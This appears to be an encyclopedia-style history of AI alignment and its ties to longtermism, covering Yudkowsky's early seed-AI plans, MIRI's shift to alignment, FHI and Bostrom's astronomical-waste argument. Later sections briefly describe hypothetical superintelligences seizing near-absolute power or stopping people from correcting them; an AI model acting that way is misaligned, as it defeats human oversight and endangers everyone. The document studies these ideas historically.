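# The history of AI alignment as a longtermist field

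## What alignment and longtermism are, and the common account of their history

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. Its researchers focus mainly on systems more capable than people. The field took shape in the early 2000s among a few writers and philosophers who argued that a badly designed system of that kind could destroy all of humanity's future potential. When the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, closed in 2024, it noted that AI companies, government agencies and universities were now working on questions that once had an insecure place in a single philosophy department.

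The basic difficulty can arise without advanced technology. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, a huge stock of unsalable bottles has bankrupted him. The machines worked, but the instruction left out a condition the owner took for granted, that somebody would want to buy the bottles. Wiener concluded from such cases that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

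Definitions of alignment differ, and the choice of definition affects when its history begins. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on the models behind chatbots, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, that a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The survey finds this too general, since almost every AI model tries to do what its makers want, and adds that the word tacitly refers to highly capable systems. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, instead call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of some person, institution or humanity as a whole. A machine that tries to do what people want but does it badly could therefore be aligned by Christiano's definition but not by theirs. Either definition, taken broadly, covers Wiener's bottles and makes the subject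 at least as old as 1960. The field began around 2000 only if it is limited to the concern with machines that surpass people.

### The terms

General AI (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Writers draw the line in different places, so a forecast of general AI means little without the forecaster's definition. Superintelligence is far more capable than general AI. Burden et al. use the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". A timeline is a forecast of when general AI will arrive, usually given as probabilities over a range of years. People with "short timelines" expect it soon.

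An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This potential, usually called long-term potential, is all the value that humanity and its descendants could still realise if no such catastrophe occurs. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would count as an existential catastrophe, but a war that killed hundreds of millions would not if the survivors could rebuild.

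Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill coined the word in 2017, according to The Conversation's *Longtermism*. Critics often use it for a stronger view. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog group that studies automated systems, defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects "should dominate decision-making relative to present concerns", so that a change in the probability of extinction outweighs building a hospital. Philosophers call that strong longtermism. Much of the dispute is about whether the future is *a* key priority or *the* key priority, and someone who holds the milder view can consistently support building hospitals.

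A person can worry about existential risk without being a longtermist. Anyone who thinks that AI may well kill everybody within thirty years has enough reason to work on alignment for the sake of people already alive. Conversely, a longtermist may decide that political institutions or moral attitudes matter more for the far future than any single catastrophe. The two concerns overlap heavily in practice, so it is hard to tell from a person's work which one motivates them.

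Effective altruism is a movement, named in 2011, that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history written from inside that institute, traces the movement to Toby Ord and MacAskill at Oxford. Ord's early work concerned health in poor countries, where programmes differ so much in what they achieve per pound that a donor who chooses carelessly can lose 99 per cent of the possible benefit. Concern about existential risk entered the movement partly through the institute, and Sandberg says effective altruists also influenced how the institute chose its topics.

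### Forerunners and chronology

People had thought about machines beyond human control long before anyone organised around the problem. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on the *early* construction of such a machine, and he raised the danger as a proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good's forecast that the machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge himself said he would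 be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought nobody could prevent it, and that the physical extinction of the human race was one possible result.

Good and Vinge thus both expected the event within about 37 years of writing, soon enough to affect people then alive and their children.

The main dates after that, most of them from *Timeline of AI safety*, a public chronology of the field, are these.

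| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| About 2003 | MIRI turns from speeding up AI to the problem of alignment |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford |
| 2009 | LessWrong opens, a forum on reasoning and AI that grew out of the blog Overcoming Bias |
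| 2014 | Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence* |
| 2015–2017 | OpenAI starts up with backing from Elon Musk and Sam Altman (2015); the foundation Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area (2016) and grants OpenAI $30 million (2017) |
| 2017 | MacAskill proposes the word "longtermism" |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2024 | FHI closes, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decides not to renew its remaining contracts |

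By MIRI's own account, the term "alignment" came into use more than a decade after MIRI turned to the subject. Yudkowsky had called the goal "Friendly AI". Effective altruism got its name eleven years after MIRI was founded, and longtermism got its name six years after that. The founders therefore did not have the word "longtermist" when they started. They could have held the view before it had a name, and Bostrom had published an argument based on the size of the future by 2003, but anyone who calls the founders longtermists has to show that they held the view.

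Seen from late 2026, "about twenty years ago" can loosely mean 2000, 2003 or 2005, depending on which event counts as the founding. The field's first organisation was founded in 2000, but its aim then was to hasten smarter-than-human AI. The year 2003 marks the turn to alignment and is the vaguest of the three dates. MIRI places Yudkowsky's change of mind somewhere between 2000 and 2003, Burden et al. find it unclear when the organisation's shift occurred, and Yudkowsky had already published a long text called *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001.

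The founding of FHI in 2005 gave the field a place at a university, but hardly a research programme. FHI spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, with money from a European Union project. Sandberg recounts that AI safety became a major focus there only around 2010 or 2011, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Of the three dates, 2003 is probably the best for the start of alignment as a research subject, though only as a rough marker.

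### The common account

The common account is that longtermists founded the field of AI alignment when general AI seemed remote. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), an overview of the quarrels between camps in AI, presents much of this account as a stereotype in which alignment people care mainly about extinction, see the problem as technical, and are motivated by effective altruism and longtermism. Some people use "long term" as a name for the field. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), an academic paper on AI's social risks, says AI safety researchers view technology on "a much longer and wider timescale" and mentions the interest of philanthropies devoted to long-term existential risk.

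The same passage, however, has extinction as "a clear and present danger". That is less of a contradiction than it looks, because "long-term" covers two different distances. One is the number of years until general AI arrives. The other is how far beyond that date the value at stake extends. Somebody can expect general AI in fifteen years and care mostly about the million years after it. Somebody else can expect it in eighty years and worry on behalf of their grandchildren. The common account runs the two together, and it has to be taken apart before anyone can test it:

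1. General AI seemed remote to the people who founded the field.
2. Concern for the far future moved them to work on it.
3. The distance of general AI shaped what they worked on.

Any of these could be true while the others are false.

Whether an expected date for general AI counts as "remote" depends on what it is compared with. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers in FHI's early days did not see AI as moving very fast, and that FHI was unusual in thinking it could transform the world in the "not-too-far future". So people at FHI expected general AI earlier than their contemporaries did. But they also thought the most radical possibilities were worth studying even if those were a long way off, so only forecasts written down at the time, and not Sandberg's recollection, can establish what dates they had in mind.

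The claim about motive is harder to assess because it depends on whether the founders would have done the same work if only people then alive had counted. Founding documents rarely answer that question, so the next best evidence is the reasons the founders gave early on, before there were longtermist donors to please. Present-day philosophy is a poor guide to their motives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that many longtermists now name AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about AI risk may weaken the case for longtermism. In that argument longtermism depends on AI risk, whereas in the common account concern about AI risk grew out of longtermism. The close connection between the two in 2026 is little evidence of which led to the other in 2003.

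If expectations about when advanced AI would arrive shaped the research itself, research plans should have changed when those expectations did. MIRI may be an example. It reports that in 2017 its leaders grew more concerned that smarter-than-human AI might arrive relatively soon, and that it tried engineering-heavy research alongside its mathematics. But deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, had progressed rapidly since 2012, and Burden et al. credit it with showing researchers what advanced AI might look like and so encouraging experiments. Because the same systems also made general AI seem closer, a change of agenda after 2012 is not enough on its own to show whether shorter timelines or new opportunities for experiments caused it.

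### What each kind of evidence can show

Mission statements and founding documents are useful because they have dates, but they record the reasons people chose to give in public. MIRI's original purpose, for example, has been described in three ways. MIRI now says it was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its tax filings, as quoted in *Timeline of AI safety*, gave it as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Open Philanthropy, a funder, later described a more cautious-sounding mission to help humanity prepare for machines more intelligent than people. The tax wording is the closest in time and fits MIRI's account better than Open Philanthropy's. MIRI's account is also somewhat more credible because it is embarrassing for an organisation that now wants AI development stopped to admit that it began by trying to speed it up. However, the tax wording stayed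 in use through 2006, some three years after MIRI turned to alignment.

The wording on FHI's website may mislead in a similar way. In 2005 the institute's stated aim was to understand humanity's "long-term prospects". By 2008 it was only to bring "excellent scholarship" to "big picture questions", a version Sandberg calls blander, and by 2017 the institute said it was exploring how to ensure "a long flourishing future". Sandberg thinks the goals stayed fairly clear throughout. If so, a reader who judged the institute's concern for the far future by this wording would see a dip that didn't happen.

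Philosophical arguments show which reasons were available and whether the conclusions follow from them. Formal models do the same, under stated assumptions, for questions of timing, such as whether to work on a risk now or later. Neither shows that anyone acted on those reasons. Forecasts and surveys are better evidence of belief because they record what people expected before anyone knew the outcome. Surveys of AI experts can still mislead readers about what the field's founders believed, since the founders often disagreed with the experts.

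Grant records reliably show who paid whom, how much and when. They are less reliable evidence of why, and a funder's reasons may differ from the recipient's. Lists of publications also partly reflect what others would fund. Sandberg writes that in FHI's lean early years, its staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Research agendas are better evidence of what people wanted to do, though they were also written to persuade readers.

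Memoirs and statements of motive are the only direct testimony about why people acted, but their authors know how events turned out. *Diary of a Doomer*, a professor's recollections of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, describes how the alignment problem went from being dismissed by most researchers to being accepted by the whole field within a few years of the first capable language models. That may well be right, but someone who spent those years on the losing side has reason to remember the dismissals vividly. Sandberg warns that his own history will be biased and incomplete. He writes in one chapter that AI has been a major focus of FHI "since the earliest days", and in another that AI safety became one only around 2010. Both can be true, because members discussed AI for years, at first mostly as a way to amplify human abilities, before research on its safety became central. But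 someone who read only the first of those chapters would date FHI's alignment work about five years too early.

Outsiders have less stake in the story and can notice habits that members no longer see. Fieldworkers can also compare what people do with what they say. But the outside accounts *AI Development for the Public Interest* and *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* date from 2021 and 2023, when effective altruism already had funding and the term "longtermism" was in use. An accurate description of the field in those years may not apply to the handful of people who started it.

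## What the founders wrote and expected, 1996 to 2012

Several of the founders met by email in the 1990s, on a discussion list for people who called themselves Extropians. They were transhumanists who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including death. Ough (2025) explains in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that the name is a play on "entropy", the tendency towards decay, which Extropians think living beings should be able to defy. Bostrom joined the list, as did the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the American economist Robin Hanson. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left high school to teach himself, also joined and often wrote to Bostrom.

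Bostrom had studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI, then physics and computational neuroscience. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. By 2001, as Ough tells it, he was writing that nanotechnology and machine intelligence could keep humanity from reaching a transhuman future, so his interest in existential risk grew out of his hopes for what people might become. When he opened FHI, he hired Sandberg and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology and another Extropian. Bostrom and Sandberg already cared about human enhancement, so FHI's early research on it was probably more than a way to get European funding.

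List members often argued about the Singularity, Vinge's name for the point at which technology creates minds greater than human ones. One of them wrote in December 1996 that "there will be no Singularity" and that a good future would take hard work. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, replied that nobody could accuse him of idleness, because he had just published a practical guide to raising human intelligence. Sandberg disliked talk of the Singularity as an unknowable transformation because he thought such talk ended inquiry and made people feel helpless. Yudkowsky was the one who kept predicting dates for the Singularity.

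### Forecasts and targets

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message from 1998, Yudkowsky recalled reading in Vinge's *True Names* that history would reach a point beyond human understanding. He decided on the spot that this would be his life's work. He published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" later that same year, 1996, when he was 17. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he told the list that the essay contained an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

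The essay opens with a calculation, which the blogger Papworth (2005) reproduced in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computing speed doubles every two years while human engineers do the work. If AI systems as capable as people take over, their speed doubles after two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so speed would grow without limit within four years of the first human-level AI. Yudkowsky calculated that computers would match the raw processing power of the brain in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner. The 2021 figure may not date from 1996, since a commenter on the LessWrong post *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no copy of the essay older than a revision from 2000.

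By 1999 Yudkowsky was using 2020 as his date for AI. When a list member asked where the date came from, Yudkowsky (1999) explained in *Re: Singularity?* that it was "Current Rate No Singularity", meaning the year AI would arrive if work continued at its present pace and no other radical technology came first. He did not intend to let work continue at that pace. That June, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project* that "The futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals".

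Some of Yudkowsky's dates were forecasts and others were targets, and later readers have confused the two. The technology writer Kevin Kelly listed 2005 as Yudkowsky's prediction for the Singularity, but Yudkowsky had written that he did not project a date. His target was 2005, and he thought he had a reasonable chance of reaching it if somebody gave him $100 million a year.

### The race against nanotechnology

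Yudkowsky described what he wanted most fully in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. Each redesign would make it more intelligent and better able to do the next, until it surpassed people and could decide for itself what to do. He set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005.

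Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule. He thought there was an even chance of it by about 2010. He expected armies to turn it into weapons at once, and he saw a significant probability that the resulting war would wipe out humanity. He considered smarter-than-human AI the best hope of preventing this, but he estimated that it was ten years behind nanotechnology. He believed that investment could close the gap, because AI research was easy to speed up. Uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, would come too late, because he didn't expect it until 2040. The founding plan therefore already addressed an existential risk, but the risk came from nanotechnology, and AI was the remedy.

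Yudkowsky also described how he chose between plans. Each action *A* gives every possible future *F* some probability, each future has a value *G*, and the best action is the one with the highest sum:

V(*A*) = Σ P(*F* | *A*) × G(*F*)

In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. For another action, the chances are 20 per cent and 45 per cent. The second is better if the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. He said he never did the arithmetic, since rough orders of magnitude were usually enough. His first rule for using the method was "Don't toast the planet; don't lose permanently."

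In a passage that bears directly on motive, he wrote that everybody would try to save the six billion people on Earth, but that the survival of the species had to come first and the survival of individuals, himself included, second. He wanted self-sustaining stations in space in case nanotechnology came before AI, because he thought someone would eventually build AI as long as intelligence survived in the Solar System. He took the same view of nuclear war. He expected it to set civilisation back ten or fifty years, so he thought it was worth storing knowledge of AI where it might outlast the war and help the next attempt.

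Someone who cared only about people already alive would have had little reason to rank things that way. Yudkowsky added that the two goals were unlikely to conflict directly, and he counted billions of deaths as at least a partial failure. Still, the ranking is good evidence that he held something close to longtermism seventeen years before the word existed, while expecting the decisive events within about ten years.

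He proposed that volunteers write the core software as an open-source project, modeled on the Linux operating system, with an AI industry growing up around it. He estimated that a nonprofit institute would need only about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. Once MIRI existed, in July 2000, he added a note calling much of this obsolete, because a private team could perhaps build the seed AI with fewer resources.

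In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) told a mailing list that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing" himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. Samantha Atkins, another member, asked where the project plan, funding and staff were. MIRI hoped to finish in about 2008. *The next 100 months*, an imagined chronicle posted by a list member in late 1999, had already used that year, with the institute starting its seed AI on 8 January 2008. Yudkowsky's outer limit was still 2020. Another message in the 2001 thread, evidently his, describes 2025 as "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

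### Friendly AI before and after the reversal

*Creating Friendly AI* appeared five months after that exchange. Its goal was an AI whose actions would, on the whole, benefit humanity. The reason it gave, which Burden et al. quote, was that the first AI to improve itself past human level would potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world". If so, everything else would depend on what that AI wanted.

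Yudkowsky's design gave the AI the overriding goal of becoming friendlier. The AI would treat its current idea of friendliness as a hypothesis and revise it by Bayesian methods, which adjust probabilities as evidence comes in. It would then have reason to correct its programmers' mistakes. The danger he described came from the speed of self-improvement, so his argument would apply equally to an AI built in 2008 or 2108.

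In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky considered whose values such a machine should have. He proposed that it do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and that it act only where those improved wishes agree. This would keep the programmers from permanently imposing their own moral opinions on everyone. As Burden et al. point out, the idea was more a design philosophy than a blueprint, and Yudkowsky left open how much agreement would be enough. This argument, too, does not depend on when general AI arrives.

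MIRI changed its purpose between those two texts. MIRI (2024) explains that its founders had been in a hurry because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, nobody would have to choose the machine's goals, because it would work out what is right better than people can, and then do it. The phrase "Interim Meaning of Life" fits this reasoning, since a superior mind would presumably find the real meaning.

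The last step is weak because a mind could know exactly what people mean by "good" and have no wish to bring it about. Once Yudkowsky accepted this, hurrying looked dangerous. A seed AI finished by 2008 with the wrong goals would not save humanity from nanotechnology, and might itself destroy humanity.

According to MIRI, Yudkowsky looked into the alignment problem and concluded that he had been completely wrong, and the organisation shifted its focus around 2003. His own blog posts from 2008 describe a slower and more embarrassing change of mind. In about 2000 he began to think about giving an AI a morality, in case there was no objective morality for it to find. For some time he took that possibility more and more seriously, but he did not admit that he had been wrong and kept finding new justifications for his existing plan. He concluded only later that his original project could have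 killed everyone if it had succeeded.

The posts were written about five years after the events, and the MIRI account about twenty years after. The posts also fit the documents better. They explain why MIRI dates its turn to alignment to 2003, even though it had "Friendly" in its tax filings and published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. MIRI first treated friendliness as a safety feature of a project it was still racing to finish, and later came to see it as the main problem and a reason not to finish too soon.

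The MIRI account also leaves out nanotechnology, which was the main reason for speed in the plan of 2000. Yudkowsky wrote there that humanity could not risk being "picky" about what kind of Singularity it got. He doubted that it mattered whether an adult mind had started out as a baby human or a baby AI. Haste seemed necessary because of the expected war, and the belief about morality made it seem safe. Still, given what the plan says about the survival of the species, MIRI's claim that it has always aimed for a good long-term future is more credible than such claims often are.

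In 1998 Bostrom wrote that it was wrong to expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to "revolt" and adopt some worthy goal of its own. He thought such a machine could have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. But he found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one, and thought a machine would have unintended values only if its makers made a serious mistake. He already accepted the premise of the later argument for alignment research, but did not yet think that the mistake would be easy to make.

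### The plan for a small team

Even after giving up the race, Yudkowsky concluded that somebody had to build a Friendly AI, and that MIRI should do it. If the first superintelligence would have almost unlimited power, publishing good advice and hoping that its makers read it was not enough. He was still arguing for this plan in a 2011 video. By about 2010, however, MIRI's stated aim was broader. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described it as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, agreed on new bylaws under which the organisation would build a Friendly AI itself only "as necessary". The wording was a compromise, and Muehlhauser hoped that MIRI would never need to build one.

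The computer engineer Wei Dai began to argue against this plan in 2004. He thought that people are very bad at philosophy and strategy and usually cannot tell when they have gone wrong. He objected that a small team, possibly with only one philosopher, would be settling questions of value for the whole world and would be unable to see some of the dangers. He preferred to delay AI and use the time to raise more highly gifted researchers, for example through embryo selection. In recent years he has also cited the plan as evidence that MIRI, which many admirers remember for its clear thinking, made strategic errors as large as those of the funders it criticised.

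Dai also says that MIRI still held the plan in 2016. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts this and asked him for a source. Dai answered that he knew of no clear retraction of the plan as it stood in 2013, and that someone who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 had told him MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards general AI. He accepts that by 2016 MIRI's plan was shifting from an AI that would run the world to a more limited one that would carry out a single decisive task. The evidence up to 2013 is strong because the people in charge stated the plan themselves. Ngo's doubt about 2016 is reasonable, since the evidence for that year is one person's recollection and the lack of a retraction.

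Ngo's other reply is that the plan would have failed safely. Its first step was to work out the mathematics of reasoning and goals, and a team that never got past that step would have built nothing dangerous. This answers the worry about a team that fails early, but it answers Dai's worry less well, because his concern is a team that succeeds at the mathematics and then has to choose what to build.

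The plan also implied that general AI could seem near for MIRI even if it seemed distant for everyone else. A handful of people with little money could hope to build it first only if it depended mainly on a few insights that the rest of the field was not close to having. Yudkowsky held this view in 2000, when he expected AI in 2020 from the world at large and between 2005 and 2010 from his own project.

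### Summits, blogs and LessWrong

According to MIRI, from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to establish communities and fields of inquiry, rather than build AI or solve alignment. These communities and fields were concerned with existential risk and with "domain-general problem-solving ability", the skill of thinking well about any subject.

Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference, at Stanford in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Bostrom, Drexler and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter spoke at the first one, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the second. The people running the conference had stopped trying to hasten general AI by 2010, but that year's speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind the same year to try to build it.

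Yudkowsky and Hanson blogged at Overcoming Bias, where for long stretches Yudkowsky posted an essay almost every day on probability, self-deception, evolution and morality. In 2009, LessWrong opened as a site for readers of those essays. Yudkowsky meant the essays to help with AI indirectly. Engineers normally learn from failures, but if the first misaligned superintelligence would be fatal, researchers have to get the answer right by argument. He thought that hardly anyone could do this reliably, least of all about minds unlike their own, and he hoped that some people who learned to reason better would go on to work on the problem. MIRI's 2011 strategic plan listed LessWrong and the Summit as ways to mobilise people and resources.

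Yudkowsky's main academic statement from these years is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. Ough treats his collaboration with Bostrom as the moment Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter to get people to prepare for AI before they needed to. He argued that readers go wrong because they picture an AI as a kind of person, friendly or hostile, when it would be a powerful means of reaching whatever goals it happened to have.

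He also warned against judging the speed of a working AI by the speed of AI research. Physicists spent years learning how to start a nuclear chain reaction, but once started, the reaction multiplied within minutes. Decades of slow progress in AI therefore do not guarantee that the last steps will be slow. The chapter's case for preparing does not depend on any particular year, whereas nearly everything in the plan of 2000 followed from a deadline.

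The same is true of Yudkowsky and Hanson's debate on their blog in late 2008, which MIRI later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to improve itself so quickly that it would far surpass the rest of the world. Hanson expected improvements to spread through the whole economy, with no one project far ahead. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve once it could improve itself, and either view is compatible with AI reaching that point soon or in the distant future.

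Teaching strangers to think clearly, in the hope that a few will become researchers, takes many years to produce results. MIRI would not have begun it in 2006 if it still meant to finish a seed AI by 2008. Its leaders probably now expected general AI later than they had in 2001. They probably also wanted more people because their change of mind about morality had made the task much harder, which was a reason to recruit however little time they thought was left. In 2013 MIRI turned to mathematical research. It had already handed the Summit to another organisation and left the teaching of rationality to a separate centre, which suggests that it thought the recruiting had gone far enough for the research to start.

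### Whether general AI seemed remote

Documents from 1996 to 2001 clearly show that neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom thought of superhuman AI as a problem for distant generations. Yudkowsky forecast it for around 2020 and set targets between 2005 and 2010, so he expected it by his early forties. Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that it would come within the first third of the twenty-first century.

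There is much less evidence of Yudkowsky's timelines after the turn to alignment. In a later summary of his position on his website, he writes that technology will surpass human intelligence "very shortly – on a historical scale", which could mean ten years or eighty. He adds that the Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. That removes the basis for his old figure of 2021, and he doesn't replace it. In 2013, when he told funders and researchers why MIRI should not rely on advising others, he used the example of an AI project thirty years in the future. This was an illustration rather than a forecast, but he probably would not have chosen it in 2001.

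The common account is therefore wrong about the people who set up MIRI in 2000, who thought general AI was close and wanted it sooner. It may still be right about some of the years after 2003, when alignment became their subject. Yudkowsky's early predictions of when general AI would arrive can't settle this, because they were part of a project he had abandoned by then. He has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

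## The argument from humanity's long-term potential

Around the time Yudkowsky gave up his race to build AI, Bostrom published an argument for caution that holds whether general AI is ten years away or two hundred. It starts from a comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the English philosopher Derek Parfit, between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. In a world of eight billion people, the second war would kill 80 million more than the first, so it would be about one per cent worse if only the deaths count. Parfit thought it would be many times worse, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and their descendants might go on for a very long time, while nobody would be born after the second.

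Someone can agree with Parfit without caring how many people the future holds. Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, lists other losses philosophers have pointed to. Extinction would end every nation, culture and family, stop all art and science, and leave unfinished what earlier generations had begun. Bostrom's version of the argument, however, depends on the number of future lives.

### Speed or safety

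In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) named the kind of disaster that Parfit's second war represents. He defined an existential risk as one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His subjective estimate of the chance of an existential disaster was at least 25 per cent.

A year later, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how much potential there was to lose. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that it holds about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might build computers around each star that run 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. The sum is then:

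10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per brain = 10³⁸ minds at any one time

If each mind lives for about a century, every century's delay in colonising the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay. These would be simulated people, and Bostrom knew that many readers would object to counting them, so he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star. That still gives a loss of more than 10¹³ lives per second. He said it mattered only that the numbers were huge, not exactly what they were.

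Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should care far more about safety than about speed. By his argument, bringing colonisation forward by a single second would add more lives than all the charities in history have saved. But galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody can realistically change the date of colonisation by more than years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the time available.

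His main figure follows from a short calculation. Let the usable future last *T* years, with its value spread evenly over them, and let *p* be the chance that humanity reaches it. A delay of *d* years costs *p* × *d*/*T* of the whole. One percentage point less existential risk gains 0.01 of the whole. The two are equal when

*d* = 0.01 × *T* / *p*

If *T* is a billion years and *p* is close to one, the acceptable delay *d* is 10 million years. A longer future or a lower chance of reaching it makes *d* larger, which is why Bostrom could write that a single percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

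The number of lives cancels out of this calculation. A utilitarian who rejects simulated minds, and so counts 10²³ people at a time instead of 10³⁸, should make the same choice between speed and safety. The size of the population matters only when comparing existential risk with other causes, such as poverty relief. There too, Bostrom told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

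He thought many people who aren't utilitarians should agree. They might value friendship, beauty or noble character as well as happiness. The conclusion still follows if they think a good life counts just as much however many other people have good lives, and if they don't value things less merely for being in the future. It doesn't follow for someone who thinks preventing possible lives is no loss in itself.

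### From existential risk to alignment

*Astronomical Waste* barely mentions AI. A reader convinced by it in 2003 could have worked to reduce the risks from nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, and Bostrom's 2002 list of dangers gave no special reason to choose AI. He ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth.

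The argument from the size of the future to alignment research requires three more premises. The first is that superintelligence is possible. The second is that it could fix the course of the future permanently. Bostrom's example was a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Such a machine could also stop anyone from correcting the mistake. The third premise is that people can influence a superintelligence's goals beforehand. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, called superintelligence the most important invention anyone would ever make, and gave its designers the job of choosing its original motivations.

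The argument depends mostly on the second premise. AI would be one dangerous technology among many if people could correct a badly designed superintelligence after a few bad years, but if they couldn't, a choice that a few engineers make in one decade would affect everything that came later. AI also differs from the other items on Bostrom's list because its permanent effects could benefit humanity. Deflecting an asteroid does nothing to prevent the next plague, whereas a superintelligence with good goals might deal with both.

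Research is worth doing only if the third premise holds. Otherwise, the only way to avoid the danger would be not to build the machine. But influence over the machine's goals isn't enough to secure a good future. The 2002 paper included a case in which a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and permanently imposes its own values on the world. Bostrom classed this as an existential disaster even though the machine would be perfectly aligned with its owners.

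None of the three premises includes a date, so under them the stakes are as high for a superintelligence built in 2200 as for one built in 2030. They leave open whether work done long in advance would help.

### How the argument became longtermism

Bostrom used a lower estimate of the number of future lives in a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so the claim implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Earth alone would produce that many if it supported a billion people at a time, each living for a century, for a billion years. The argument therefore does not depend on space travel or simulated minds.

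The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this claim literally, and he repeats the remark in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). If lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point outweighs a hundred million lives, a government could excuse almost anything by asserting that it lowers the risk by that much, and nobody could check.

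Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is mostly about what a superintelligent machine might do and how people might control it, but it closes with the moral argument. Bostrom says "our principal moral priority" is to reduce existential risk and find a path to a "compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". He adds in brackets that this holds at least from an impersonal and secular perspective. From an impersonal perspective, possible people count as well as actual ones, so he was leaving room for readers who think only actual people count.

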